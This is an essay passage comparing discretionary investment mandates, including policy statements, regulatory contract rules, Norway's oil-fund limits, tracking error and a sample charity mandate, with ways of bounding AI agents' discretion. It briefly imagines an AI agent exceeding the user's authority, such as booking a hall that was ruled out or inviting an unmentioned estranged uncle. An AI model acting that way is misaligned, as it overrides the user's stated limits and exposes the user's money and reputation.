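# Discretionary investment mandates as a precedent for bounding the discretion of AI agents

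## What is a discretionary investment mandate, and why compare it with delegation to an AI agent?

A discretionary investment mandate is a client's written authority for a manager to invest within stated objectives and limits without seeking approval for each decision. Individuals, family trusts, charities and pension funds all use such mandates. The client still owns the money, agrees the terms and can end the arrangement. The manager decides what to buy and sell, how much and when. Because the manager acts alone between reports, the client relies heavily on the terms written beforehand and on being able to find out afterwards what the manager did. In 2026 several researchers proposed similar arrangements for governing AI agents, which are software systems that take actions to pursue a goal.

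### One client and one manager

Suppose a retired client has $500,000 at an investment firm, where a manager follows the account. The client wants 60% in shares and the rest in bonds. After a good year in the stock market, shares make up 70%. Someone should sell some shares and buy bonds, and who does this depends on the service the client has chosen.

With an execution-only service, the firm does nothing until the client notices the drift and orders the sale. In the rulebook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), an *execution-only transaction* is a trade that a firm carries out on the client's specific instructions without advising on its merits. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, considers the service suitable for people who know exactly what they want and know enough to decide for themselves.

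With an advisory service, when a portfolio drifts from its intended mix, the manager recommends a sale and waits for the client, who may agree, refuse or be unavailable. Parmenion, a British investment platform, says the advisory client must approve every purchase, sale, fund switch and rebalancing (trading back to the intended mix), and so has to be available to answer each proposal.

With a discretionary service, the manager sells the shares that day and the client reads about it in the next statement. The FCA calls this *portfolio management* and defines it as managing portfolios under mandates from clients "on a discretionary client-by-client basis". "Client-by-client" distinguishes the service from an ordinary investment fund, where every investor holds part of the same portfolio whatever their circumstances.

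Banks tend to present these services as points on a scale. HSBC's *How do you want to manage your portfolio?* places execution-only at the end where the customer has the most control, managed portfolios at the other end and advice in between. Regulators draw a much sharper line, based on whether the customer is consulted about each trade. FINRA's *Discretionary Trading*, a guide for investors from the body that oversees American brokers, explains that a broker exercises discretion by trading in a customer's account without first consulting the customer. In general the broker may do so only if the customer has agreed in writing and the broker's firm has approved the account for it. The guide describes a Florida representative who discussed his general strategy with three customers, then placed 14 trades in their accounts without asking them about each one. FINRA fined and suspended him because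 the customers' understanding of the strategy did not authorize the individual trades.

### Principal, agent, mandate, policy statement

Lawyers and economists call the client the principal and the manager the agent, because the manager acts on the client's behalf. Discretion is the agent's freedom to choose among permitted actions using its own judgment.

"Agent" has a different meaning in computing, and the two meanings are easily confused. Ruppert, writing as a senior FINRA official in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, distinguishes them. An agent in the ordinary sense is someone authorized to act for a person or organization, while an AI agent is a program that can plan and complete tasks without human intervention. An AI agent might therefore pursue a goal capably without anyone's authorization, or with authorization for only part of what it is doing.

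A mandate gives an agent the authority to act for a principal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that act on their own initiative, defines a mandate minimally as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorization and can revoke, and from which the agent's behavior on the principal's behalf originates. By this definition, even a thermostat setting is a small, partial mandate, because the person who sets the temperature gives the device a task and can cancel it at will. The definition does not require the agent to have skill, loyalty or good judgment, so an investor who wants those qualities has to get them some other way.

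The investment policy statement (IPS) is a fuller document than the mandate. It records an investor's objectives, risk tolerance, constraints, division of responsibilities and review procedure. *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Individual Investors* (2010), guidance from CFA Institute, the global association of investment professionals, offers sample wording that shows how the mandate and the IPS fit together. In one sentence, the trustees of a fictional family trust appoint an adviser with "exclusive discretionary authority" to invest consistently with the policies in the IPS, except for one portfolio, which a family member runs alone. An IPS can also govern an advisory relationship. In another sample, a couple approve the statement and every revision to it, while their adviser monitors how it is applied and must promptly tell them of any violation.

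A client can grant discretion with hardly any of this. According to *Different types of discretionary accounts and fee models*, from Hong Kong's investor-education council, IFEC, some brokerage firms run discretionary accounts as a sideline and set up no investment mandate. The client authorizes the firm to trade without saying what the trades are meant to achieve. The account manager usually earns a commission on the trades, and so earns more by trading more.

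### Why clients hand over the decision

The textbook reason for granting discretion is that the manager knows more about markets than the client does. Discretion also lets the manager act quickly. XY Planning Network, an organization of American financial planners, gives the example of an adviser who wants to rebalance portfolios after a sharp market move, or to sell holdings at a loss to reduce clients' tax bills. If the adviser has to ask each client first, prices may have moved again by the time they have all replied. A few days' wait may matter little to a single long-term saver, but it is a real obstacle for an adviser making the same change in two hundred accounts, and clients who answer late get different results from those who answer early.

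Limited attention may be the most important reason, and economists have tried to put a value on it. Kim, Maurer and Mitchell (2013), in *Time is Money*, start from the observation that most people barely touch their investments. They cite a study of American retirement accounts in which 73% of investors never changed their allocation over a dozen years and another 14% changed it once. Their explanation is that managing money takes time that has better uses. In their model each person has one unit of time per year to divide:

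work + leisure + φ·a = 1

Here φ is the time it takes to manage a portfolio, and a equals 1 in a year when the person actively manages it and 0 otherwise. Work also builds job skills, so an hour spent on the portfolio today lowers earnings both now and in later years. When the model lets people pay an adviser to take over, about a quarter of those under 30 do so, as do a fifth of those between 30 and 65 and around 40% of retirees. Having the option is worth as much to them as a 1.2% rise in consumption every year of their lives.

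That figure comes from a calibrated model, so it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Kim and colleagues assume that shares earn the same return whoever manages them, so the whole gain comes from the client not having to think about the portfolio. If that is right, delegation can be worth paying for even when the agent is no better than the principal at the task, provided that the principal can stop thinking about it.

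Institutions face the same limit. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, argue that the tightest constraint on large investors is how much their decision-makers can handle, more than data or models. They estimate that a chief investment officer can meaningfully oversee perhaps 10 to 15 departments, and that an investment committee meets for a few hours every month or quarter and can't revise its decisions until the next meeting. All three co-founded a company in this business, so they have an interest in the argument, but it matches what the household evidence suggests.

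People also delegate for reasons that have little to do with getting a better result. In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2023) gave 589 people in the UK a series of choices between lotteries with real money at stake. For some choices, participants could pay to use the choice of an earlier participant, an "expert", instead of making their own. In the easiest task, the two options were the same coin flip with heads and tails swapped, so no expert could help, but about half the participants paid to delegate it. In the hardest task, dividing money among six risky assets, the share rose to about 60%.

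The experimenters attribute the delegation of coin flips mainly to blame shifting, which they define broadly to include any wish to avoid deciding, though some of it may be carelessness. Among the 57% of participants whose choices were consistent across tasks, about 30% still delegated the coin flip, compared with 81% for the hardest task. So difficulty matters a good deal, but a sizeable minority seems to want to avoid deciding regardless of difficulty. Many participants also chose poorly when deciding whom to trust. When shown full information, the largest group picked the expert with the highest past earnings, although the experimenters had rated that person's decisions as low quality and had warned everyone that earnings were mostly luck.

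This makes the popularity of delegation weaker evidence that the agents deserve it. It also means that some clients hire a manager partly to have someone to hold responsible.

### The same choice with an AI agent

Users of AI agents now face a version of the retired client's choice. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots had previously required a $100 plan. According to Forlini's Fortune article *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on the user's behalf without a prompt for each task, depending on which accounts the user lets it access.

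The older product, ChatGPT agent, worked more like a broker taking orders. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described a system that carried out tasks on the user's instructions and requested permission before "actions of consequence". In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that users initiated every task for the time being, but that in future the agent should be doing things "without you having to even ask". Dots do much of this. Keverenge (2026), reporting on the launch in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, described a demonstration in which a Dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot waits for approval before placing the order.

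That is an advisory service, and it works well for one dinner. It works much less well for an agent that runs all day and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A user who has to approve every email and purchase must be available for each proposal, as the advisory client was, and saves little of the attention that delegation was meant to free up. A busy user may also start approving proposals without reading them, and would then no longer have real control over what the agent does.

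The alternative is to give the agent an open goal, such as "organize my mother's 70th birthday", and leave it alone. This saves the user time but exposes their money and reputation to every guess the agent makes about budget, guests and tone. Ruppert lists acting beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority" among the risks of AI agents. An agent exceeds its actual authority if it books a hall after the user has ruled out halls. If it invites an estranged uncle whom nobody thought to mention, it may have followed its instructions and still done something the user never intended.

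OpenAI offers settings that fall between these extremes. According to Keverenge, a Dot's unprompted background research uses read-only tools, and the user can write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them. Sensitive steps such as changing a password stay with the user. These controls limit what the agent may do, much as a mandate limits an investment manager, but a mandate also states what the investor's money is for.

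Some software researchers want to write down the purpose as well. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) proposes a written policy that would state an agent's purpose, the actions it may take without human review and the cases it must hand back. The organization that deploys the agent would remain accountable. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* gives the example of an AI travel agent whose mandate is turned into standing intentions to monitor and book trips, a spending cap, a ban on unconfirmed bookings and a preference for punctuality. It identifies translating the user's wishes into those settings as one of the first points where delegation can fail.

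The explicit comparison with investment management comes from finance. Ang and colleagues had 44 AI agents divide a portfolio among asset classes, all within the bounds of a human-written investment policy statement (IPS). *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) models the wealth manager as both the client's agent and the AI system's principal. The comparison is appealing because investors have long had to delegate to people whose work they could not check decision by decision, and have developed documents, duties and review practices for doing so. Those arrangements were developed for human managers and firms, who can lose a license or pay damages, and for a task with numerical results. It is an open question whether they would work for software with access to someone's mailbox.

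To count as a workable template for AI agents, the mandate would have to pass four tests.

1. It must let the agent act unasked. If the limits are so tight that most decisions come back to the principal, the result is an advisory service under another name.
2. It must keep the agent to the principal's purposes, including in situations that the text does not mention. A spending cap alone fails this test, since an agent can waste money quite comfortably below it.
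3. It must reveal failure in time for the principal to do something about it. A quarterly report may be soon enough for a portfolio that is drifting from its target. For an email to the wrong person, it comes about three months late.
4. It must leave someone answerable: an identifiable person or firm with a duty to explain what happened and the means to put it right. The AI agent itself has no money to pay compensation and no license to lose.

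## What does a written mandate say?

Whether a mandate can pass these tests depends first on what the client puts in writing. A professional investor usually needs two kinds of document: an IPS that covers all of the investor's money, and a separate management agreement with each manager. The investment guidelines in each agreement bind that manager in running one portfolio. A pension fund with thirty managers therefore has one IPS and thirty management agreements, though a family with a single adviser may fit both documents into a few pages.

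### Policy and contract

Under *Part IV Agents, nominees and custodians* (2001), the part of the English Trustee Act on delegation, trustees may delegate investment decisions to an agent only if they have prepared a written policy statement and the agent has agreed to comply with it and any later revision. The statement must be designed to serve the trust's best interests. English law does not generally require agency agreements to be in writing, as the official commentary on the *Trustee Act 2000* (2000) notes, so the rule for investment is an exception.

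In a sample clause from CFA Institute's *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Institutional Investors* (2010), a foundation's chief investment officer hires and dismisses the outside managers. Each manager's contract contains investment guidelines, the expected investing style, performance expectations, pay and reporting duties. A manager who buys only Japanese shares can ignore much of the foundation's policy, but needs to know which ones are allowed and how much risk to take. Charities often work on a smaller scale and use one manager for everything. For them, Charity Finance Group's *Investment Policy* recommends that the policy itself state which decisions a discretionary manager can and cannot make.

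A drawback of splitting the documents is that every manager can obey its own guidelines while the whole portfolio breaks the policy. Suppose the policy caps technology shares at 30% of the total, and two managers with no such cap both buy heavily into them. The portfolio could exceed 30% without either manager breaching its contract. CFA Institute advises investors whose managers have different borrowing allowances to make someone accountable for the overall level of borrowing.

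Norway's oil fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, has a longer chain of mandates. The finance ministry gives a mandate to Norges Bank, the central bank, whose board gives a more detailed one to the head of the bank's investment arm. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment Mandate Government Pension Fund Global* requires a formal mandate for every portfolio further down the chain, whether an employee or an outside firm runs it. Each must specify at least the permitted investments and risk limits. If the board's mandate conflicts with the ministry's, the ministry's prevails.

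European law sets minimum contents for the contract. Article 58 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires an investment firm to sign a written agreement with its client. For portfolio management, the agreement must include the types of financial instrument the manager may buy and sell, the types of transaction it may carry out, and any prohibited instruments or transactions. Britain revoked its copy of the regulation in October 2025, but the FCA's *PS25/13* (2025) moved the requirements for firms into the regulator's rulebook and kept their substance.

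Article 47 requires the firm to tell the client, before the service starts, the management objectives, the level of risk that the manager's discretion should reflect, any specific constraints on that discretion, and any benchmark, among other things. Article 58, which covers what the agreement must contain, does not list the client's objectives. A contract could therefore meet Article 58 with little more than a description of the service and a list of permitted and forbidden trades. Such a list would prevent some mistakes, but it would not state what the client wants the investments to achieve.

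### The policy statement, part by part

An IPS begins by stating who the investor is and which assets the policy covers. A sample policy in CFA Institute's guide for individuals covers a man's own portfolios, those he shares with his wife, the charitable trusts he set up and his children's accounts. Nobody has a duty under the policy to look after an account that it leaves out.

The institutional samples also assign responsibilities. A board or its investment committee approves the policy, the staff propose changes and carry it out, and a custodian bank (which holds the assets) reports on the positions each month, so the people making the investments are not the only ones tracking the results. One sample clause weakens this check by having the chief investment officer "review and approve" the bank's report before the committee sees it. The officer should probably not have that power, since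 the report may show poor results that the officer has to explain.

The return objective ties the investments to what the investor needs to pay for. A sample foundation aims for 5% a year above inflation, measured over rolling periods of 12 quarters. *What does the recent Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission case mean for your charity's investment policy?*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes real trustees with a similar aim of consumer price inflation plus 5% a year, averaged over rolling five-year periods. Such returns are hard to earn, so CFA Institute recommends checking the targets against a "spending calculus". Its example starts with an expected return of 7.5%. After fees of 1.2%, inflation of 2.8%, and tax of 32% on the gain, the trust can spend about 1.2% of its value a year (plain subtraction gives 1.1%), and a family that spent the full 7.5% would use up its capital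 quite quickly.

*Basics of Portfolio Planning and Construction*, part of CFA Institute's 2026 training curriculum, divides risk tolerance into the client's ability to take risk and willingness to take it. A retiree whose pension covers every bill can afford a large loss but may still sell everything in a panic. Someone with no income outside the portfolio may be willing to risk money needed for rent. The IPS is meant to express both ability and willingness in terms the manager can use. In one sample, a couple tell their adviser in an interview that losing more than 33% in any 12 months would be intolerable, and at that point the adviser must act to reduce the risk of further loss. This threshold doesn't guarantee a maximum loss, because a sudden crash may carry the portfolio well past it before anyone can sell.

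The curriculum usually groups constraints under five headings: liquidity, time horizon, tax, law and regulation, and unique circumstances. Liquidity means being able to raise cash without selling at a bad price. A sample college that pays out up to 7% of its endowment each year keeps at least 10% in assets it can sell quickly. The time horizon also affects how long the client should wait before judging the manager. The same guide suggests 12 quarters for most assets and five years for property and private companies. Tax can make a profitable sale a poor idea, and the law may restrict what a trust or pension fund can own.

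Unique circumstances include the client's moral objections, some of which can be written down much more precisely than others. One sample foundation refuses to invest in any business with revenue from nuclear power or armaments, a rule a clerk could check for most companies. In another sample, a client bars companies whose products are "contrary to the teachings of the Catholic Church", and the adviser must review the portfolio monthly and sell any offending holding immediately. The duty to sell is strict, but the adviser still has to decide which holdings are offending, and two conscientious advisers could easily disagree about a pharmaceutical company.

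The remaining parts are meant to keep the portfolio in line with the policy. The investor fixes the risk measures in advance, because a manager who could change them each quarter could pick one that hides a problem. The IPS also sets ranges around the target mix and a procedure for rebalancing. In the institutional sample, the chief investment officer has two business days after an allocation leaves its range to bring it back at least halfway to the target. If the target for shares is 60%, with a range of five points either side, an allocation that reached 66% would have to come down to between 60% and 62.5%. In the individual sample, the adviser proposes trades at the start of each quarter, waits for the family's approval, and skips any trade below $50,000. The adviser therefore has no discretion over rebalancing, but a client could combine this arrangement with discretion over everything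 else.

Finally, the investor reviews the policy itself, at least once a year in the individual sample and at every quarterly committee meeting in the institutional one. Both guides suggest putting the asset mix in an appendix so that the client can revise it without approving a whole new statement. They also say that a written policy gives investors a course of action in a market panic that they chose in calmer times, so the IPS partly protects clients from their own decisions.

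### Four ways to bound discretion

Most clauses that restrict a manager use a list of permitted actions, a numerical cap, a limit on departures from a benchmark, or a statement of purpose.

A mandate can list what the manager may do or what it may not do. If somebody invents a new kind of investment, a manager with a list of permissions can't buy it until the client adds it to the list, while a manager with a list of prohibitions can buy it until the client notices and objects. The Norwegian mandate relies mainly on permission, since the fund may invest only in instruments, markets and government issuers that the board has approved. Norges Bank's *Investment Mandate* (2019), an earlier version, also prohibits some investments that the general categories would otherwise allow, such as shares in Norwegian companies.

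Numerical caps limit how much of a permitted investment the manager may hold. The 2019 mandate allows the manager to hold shares, but no more than 10% of the votes in any one company, with an exception for property companies. Caps are easy to check, and they work even if the manager's judgment is poor. Their weakness is that they forbid an 11% holding even when there is a good reason for it.

A mandate's wording shows how strictly the client intends each limit. Some Norwegian limits use "shall not exceed", which makes them hard limits. Others ask the chief executive to "organise the management with the aim that" a figure stays below some level, which is closer to a soft target, because the manager has to plan to meet it but markets may push the figure over. Price changes can also push a portfolio past a hard limit, so the current mandate has a procedure for any excess. The chief executive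 notifies the board and works out how to get back within the limit in an "appropriate and cost-effective manner". An immediate forced sale might cost the fund more than the breach.

A benchmark bounds discretion in a different way. The client picks a reference portfolio, usually made of published indexes, and limits how far the manager's results may stray from it. The usual measure is tracking error. With P as the portfolio's return and B as the benchmark's, Morningstar's *What is Tracking Error* gives the formula:

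TE = SD(P − B)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. For n yearly differences d₁ to dₙ with average d̄, it works out as:

TE = √[ Σ(dₜ − d̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Suppose a manager's returns in five successive years differ from the benchmark's by +3%, −2%, +5%, −4% and −2%. The differences average zero, their squares add up to 58, and the tracking error is √(58/4), or about 3.8%.

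A tracking error of 4% is easier to interpret if the yearly differences follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Assume also that the manager has no skill and no costs, so that the expected difference is zero. The chance of lagging the benchmark by more than 4% in a given year is then the chance of falling more than one standard deviation below the average:

Pr(P − B < −4%) = Φ(−4/4) = Φ(−1) ≈ 0.159

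Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the result is about one year in six. A lag of more than 8% has a probability of about 2.3%, or one year in 44. A client who agrees to 4% and then dismisses the manager after the first 5% shortfall has misunderstood the 4% figure, which is consistent with occasional shortfalls of that size.

Tracking error can miss serious problems. A manager who lags the benchmark by exactly 2% every year has a tracking error of zero, because the formula measures only how much the gap varies around its average. A manager who matches the benchmark exactly also has a tracking error of zero, and loses 30% when the benchmark does. The client sets most of the risk by choosing the benchmark. The Norwegian Government's *Meld. St. 7 (2025–2026) Executive Summary* states that the 70% share allocation in the oil fund's benchmark expresses the owner's risk tolerance and does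 more than any other decision to determine expected return and risk.

The client also has to decide how to estimate tracking error in advance, because a limit that works only in hindsight is of little use. Norges Bank forecasts it from the past three years of prices. In a 2025 letter to the finance ministry, it reported a forecast of 0.41 percentage points against a limit of 1.25. The gap is partly deliberate. When markets become turbulent, the forecast rises even if the manager has not traded, so a manager near the limit may have to cut positions at the worst time. Norges Bank suggested that this might justify a higher limit in future, though it considered the present one sufficient. Managers have an interest in a higher limit, but the bank is right that turbulence alone can raise the forecast. The letter also describes a problem with unlisted property. It has no continuous market price,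 so the bank has to model its returns, and the bank can't sell a building quickly if the estimated tracking error jumps.

For extreme years, Norges Bank's board also sets a 3.75% limit on expected shortfall, here the average lag behind the benchmark in the worst 2.5% of outcomes. If returns were normally distributed, a tracking error of 1.25% would imply an expected shortfall of about 2.9%. The board's limit therefore allows bad years to be somewhat worse than a normal distribution would imply.

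A statement of purpose guides the manager's choice among portfolios that the other devices all permit. The oil fund's purpose is the highest possible return after costs. A single rule can also depend on purpose. The 2019 mandate allows borrowing to carry out the management task efficiently, but not to increase exposure to risky assets, so it could permit one loan and forbid another of the same size. This rule is more flexible than a cap but much harder to check, because the reviewer has to find out why the manager borrowed.

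### One mandate in full

Suppose a charity has an endowment of $20 million. Its trustees want to make grants of $700,000 a year, rising with inflation, for as long as the charity exists. They appoint one manager with full discretion under six clauses.

| Clause | Mistake or temptation it guards against | Hard or soft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earn inflation plus 3.5% a year after fees, on average over five years | Sitting safely in deposits while inflation eats the fund | Soft target |
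| Benchmark of 60% global shares and 40% bonds | Changing the trustees' level of risk, or picking a flattering comparison afterwards | Soft target |
| Tracking error of at most 4% a year | Staking the fund on the manager's own market views | Soft target |
| At most 5% in any one issuer | Falling in love with one company | Hard limit on purchases |
| No borrowing | Magnifying a bet to rescue or improve the results | Hard limit |
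| Cash for the next 12 months' grants, topped up each quarter | Having to sell shares after a crash to pay grants | Hard limit |

The return target has to cover both grants and inflation. If inflation is 2.5%, the fund must earn about 6% after fees, or $1.2 million, of which $700,000 pays for grants and $500,000 preserves the fund's purchasing power. The target is soft because the manager can't control market returns. In a year when shares lose 20% and bonds gain 2%, the benchmark loses 11.2%. A manager who loses 9% that year has missed the target by 15 percentage points but has still done a good job, because the fund beat the benchmark. The trustees can therefore judge the manager against the benchmark and use the target mainly to test their own plan.

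The target and the benchmark can conflict. Suppose the expected return is 5% above inflation on shares and 1% above inflation on bonds. The benchmark's expected return is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%, or 3.4% above inflation before fees, which is slightly less than the trustees have asked for. The manager has to beat the benchmark to meet the target, and the simplest way to try is to hold more shares.

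The tracking-error clause leaves plenty of room for that. If the manager holds index funds and changes only the share allocation, w, the difference from the benchmark is (w − 0.6) times the gap between share and bond returns. So:

TE = |w − 0.6| × SD(share return − bond return)

If the standard deviation of that gap is 16% a year, a 4% limit allows a departure of 25 percentage points, so the manager could hold 85% in shares. If markets calm down and the standard deviation falls to 10%, the manager could hold 100% in shares. Trustees who want a mix close to 60/40 should add a range for the share allocation, as CFA Institute's guides recommend. The tracking-error limit is still useful for restricting bets that an asset range would allow, such as putting most of the share money into one industry.

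The issuer cap limits any one stake to $1 million. If a company at the cap collapses, the charity loses about a year and a half of grants, which is a serious loss but one the fund can survive. The cap needs an exception for government bonds, since otherwise the manager would have to spread the $8 million bond allocation over at least eight issuers. It must also allow for price movements. A $950,000 stake that rises by a fifth is worth $1.14 million, or about 5.6% of the fund if nothing else moves. This is a passive breach, because the manager has made no forbidden purchase. A sensible clause bars further purchases and gives the manager a fixed period to sell the excess.

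A manager bound by a "no borrowing" clause can still get the effect of borrowing without a loan. It could keep the charity's $20 million invested and add futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, on another $10 million of shares. A 20% fall in the index would then cost the charity an extra $2 million. A sample clause from CFA Institute also covers derivatives that replicate a leveraged position, and the charity's clause should too. The charity can treat this clause as a hard limit because only the manager's own decisions can breach it, whereas price changes alone can push a stake over 5%.

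The cash reserve covers a year's grants, so the manager can avoid selling shares just after prices fall. After a 25% fall, raising $700,000 would mean selling shares that were worth about $933,000 before it, and the fund would miss any recovery in those shares. The reserve will probably earn less than the rest of the fund, and it uses up a little of the tracking-error allowance because the benchmark holds no cash.

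None of the six clauses caps the charity's total loss. If shares fall by 40% and bonds hold their value, a portfolio that matches the benchmark loses 24%, or $4.8 million, and the manager has still complied with every limit. Trustees who could not accept such a loss would need to choose a benchmark with a lower proportion of shares and probably make smaller grants.

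## Does the client hand over ends or only the choice of means?

Some mandates divide the work fairly neatly between the client, who decides what the money is for, and the manager, who decides how to invest it. When trustees write six clauses for a $20 million endowment, however, the manager also has to work out part of what their objective means, which is harder to delegate safely than the choice of shares and bonds.

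### Three grades of delegation

An investor can give a broker a specific task, such as "buy 100 shares of X". The broker may choose when to place the order, but anyone with the trade record can tell whether the broker completed the task.

An investor can also fix the end and leave the means open, as in "track this index cheaply". The manager then decides whether to buy every share in the index or a representative sample, and when to trade. Tracking error and cost measure the result. The two can conflict, since buying every share usually gives a closer match but costs more, so the investor has to tell the manager how much a closer match is worth, which leaves the manager with a technical problem.

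"Preserve the charity's purchasing power" is a different kind of instruction, because the manager has to make the end more precise before anyone can tell what counts as success. Suppose the charity's $700,000 of yearly grants pays for ten nurses. If nurses' pay rises one percentage point a year faster than consumer prices, a grant budget that keeps pace with consumer prices will pay for only about eight nurses after 20 years. Whether the manager has preserved the charity's purchasing power depends on which prices the trustees had in mind, how long a shortfall may last, and what risk of failure they would accept.

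The endowment mandate gives the manager more say over ends than the index instruction does, but less than the bare phrase about purchasing power. Its clauses settle a good deal, but the return target doesn't specify a price index, so the manager has to choose one. Because the benchmark's expected return is slightly below that target, the manager also has to choose between a probable shortfall and extra risk, which is partly a decision about what the trustees want.

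### Discretion over trades and over objectives

"Discretion" here could have any of the three meanings that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished in *The Model of Rules* (1967). In the first, a sergeant told to take his five most experienced men on patrol has to use judgment, because "most experienced" can't be applied mechanically. In the second, a baseball umpire has the final say on whether a runner was out if no other umpire can overrule the call. In the third, a sergeant told to take any five men has discretion in a stronger sense, since the order contains no standard for choosing among them.

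A manager has to use judgment in choosing trades. The manager also has the final say on whether a trade happens, because nobody approves it beforehand and the client can't cancel it once another investor has bought the shares. A court or regulator may still decide later that the trade was improper and order compensation. There may be no standard for choosing between two government bonds with the same yield and maturity, but most trades have to serve the client's objectives, and some serve them better than others.

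Hard limits prevent the manager from acting even on their own judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* explains the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In Raz's example, Ann faces an important investment decision after a stressful day, and her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on her own best assessment of it. The endowment's cap on any one issuer likewise gives the manager a reason not to act on their own assessment of how much to invest in that issuer.

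The manager has much less discretion over objectives. Interpreting "purchasing power" takes judgment, but the trustees can correct the manager's interpretation at any time, and the manager is always bound by what the trustees were trying to achieve. In practice, though, if the manager never mentions choosing consumer prices over nurses' pay as the measure, the trustees won't know there is anything to correct, and the manager's interpretation will stand until somebody happens to ask.

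### Filling out an end without replacing it

A manager who makes the trustees' goal more precise might seem to be substituting a new goal for theirs. The philosopher Henry Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, offers a way to tell the two apart. Richardson calls the process specification, and presents it as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to finding means to a fixed end. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out Richardson's three conditions. Treat the original aim and the more precise version as if neither had exceptions. Then:

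1. Whatever satisfies the precise version must also satisfy the original.
2. The precise version must add substance, such as when, how, by what means or for whom, and must not simply create an exception.
3. The additions must be relevant to the original aim.

"Preserve the charity's purchasing power, measured in nurses' pay" passes, at least for a charity that spends its money on nurses. "Grow the fund as fast as possible" fails the first condition, because in a year of 5% inflation the fastest available growth might be 2%, and the fund would lose purchasing power. "Preserve purchasing power except when shares look cheap" fails because it creates an exception. The most tempting failure is probably "preserve purchasing power using only our own firm's funds". It specifies a means, and a manager could satisfy both it and the original, but the added words serve the firm's revenue and are unrelated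 to the charity's aim.

Several versions can pass and may lead to quite different portfolios. Furlan complains that defenders of specification have not adequately explained how to choose among rival versions. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), proposes choosing the one that best fits all of a person's ends, with the help of a trained perception of the situation. Endowment trustees who have promised a hospital five years of steady funding, for example, would probably reject a reading of "preserve" that tolerates a deep fall in year three, even if the fund is likely to recover by year ten. The manager can apply this test only after learning of the promise, which may not be in the mandate.

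Furlan's deeper criticism is that specification is supposed to both keep and change the content of the original norm, and it can't do both. This seems a serious problem for someone reasoning alone about a moral principle, but it is less serious for a manager, who can ask the trustees whether an added phrase matches what they meant. Richardson holds that a person who revises conflicting aims to fit together keeps what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls "reflective sovereignty" over the result. Under a mandate, the manager may do much of the revising, but the client should keep that sovereignty.

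So the client hands over the choice of means and some of the work of specifying the end, but keeps the authority to decide what the end is. That authority is only useful if the two parties keep comparing how they interpret the end. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) makes the same point about software agents, noting that stating a goal in explicit, machine-readable form does not ensure that everyone interprets it compatibly or that it stays up to date.

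### Do client and manager share an intention?

If the manager helps to specify the client's end, the two might be pursuing it together. The philosopher Michael Bratman has an influential account of what acting together requires, which Scott Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, restates and extends. Two people share an intention to do something if:

1. Each intends that they do it.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both their intentions, and in line with sub-plans that mesh, meaning that both sets of plans can succeed together.
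3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

To turn a shared intention into a shared activity, the people who hold it must also respond to each other's plans and actions. Shapiro uses a couple cooking dinner to illustrate the condition that sub-plans must mesh. One wants to add water to the pan and the other wants to add wine. If the one who wants wine secretly swaps the liquids, both have contributed to the dinner, but their sub-plans did not mesh.

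An advisory client can meet all these conditions. Suppose the adviser proposes selling shares that have grown to 70% of the portfolio, and the client objects that a sale this month would bring a large tax bill. They agree to sell half now and half after the tax year ends. Each has adjusted their plan in response to the other, and each knows what the other intends.

The result is more mixed with a discretionary client. The trustees and the manager may both intend that they invest the endowment to support its grants, and the signed mandate makes this common knowledge even if the trustees don't know about each trade. Their sub-plans mesh if cash is available on the dates when the trustees plan to pay grants. The manager's choice of shares usually doesn't conflict with the trustees' plans, because they have none about individual shares. But the relationship falls short on mutual responsiveness,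 because the manager watches the market every day and the trustees respond only when a report arrives. Bratman calls something close to this "prepackaged cooperation", in which people cooperate in making a plan but not in carrying it out. In Shapiro's example, two singers plan a duet together, but each then comes in by looking at a watch instead of listening to the other.

The trustees' power to give orders does not by itself prevent a shared intention. Shapiro imagines friends who choose a captain from among themselves for a voyage to Nova Scotia because their last trip went badly without one. The captain's orders make everyone's plans mesh, and the friends are still sailing together.

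The condition most likely to fail is that each party intends the joint activity. In Shapiro's example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to follow his instructions, then tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker replies that he doesn't care because he will be paid anyway. Baker intends to do his own part but does not intend that they paint the house. Shapiro argues that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes, the two have still intentionally painted it together. An investment manager on a flat fee could be just as indifferent to the charity's nurses and still run the portfolio competently.

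But Baker's indifference has a drawback. When Charlie quits, Baker does not pick up the brush or even tell Abel. A similarly detached manager who noticed that the charity's other savings were at risk might say nothing, because those savings were outside the portfolio. The client can require reports on some matters in advance, but can't list everything a committed colleague would mention.

### Acting through someone else

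In *Proxy Agency*, Kirk Ludwig (2017) describes a relationship that fits the discretionary client better, in which one party's act counts as something another party has done. The principal authorizes the proxy to fill a role, the proxy acts within it, and the people who deal with the proxy accept the arrangement. A simple case is a spokesperson who reads out an approved message, which resembles a broker carrying out a specified order.

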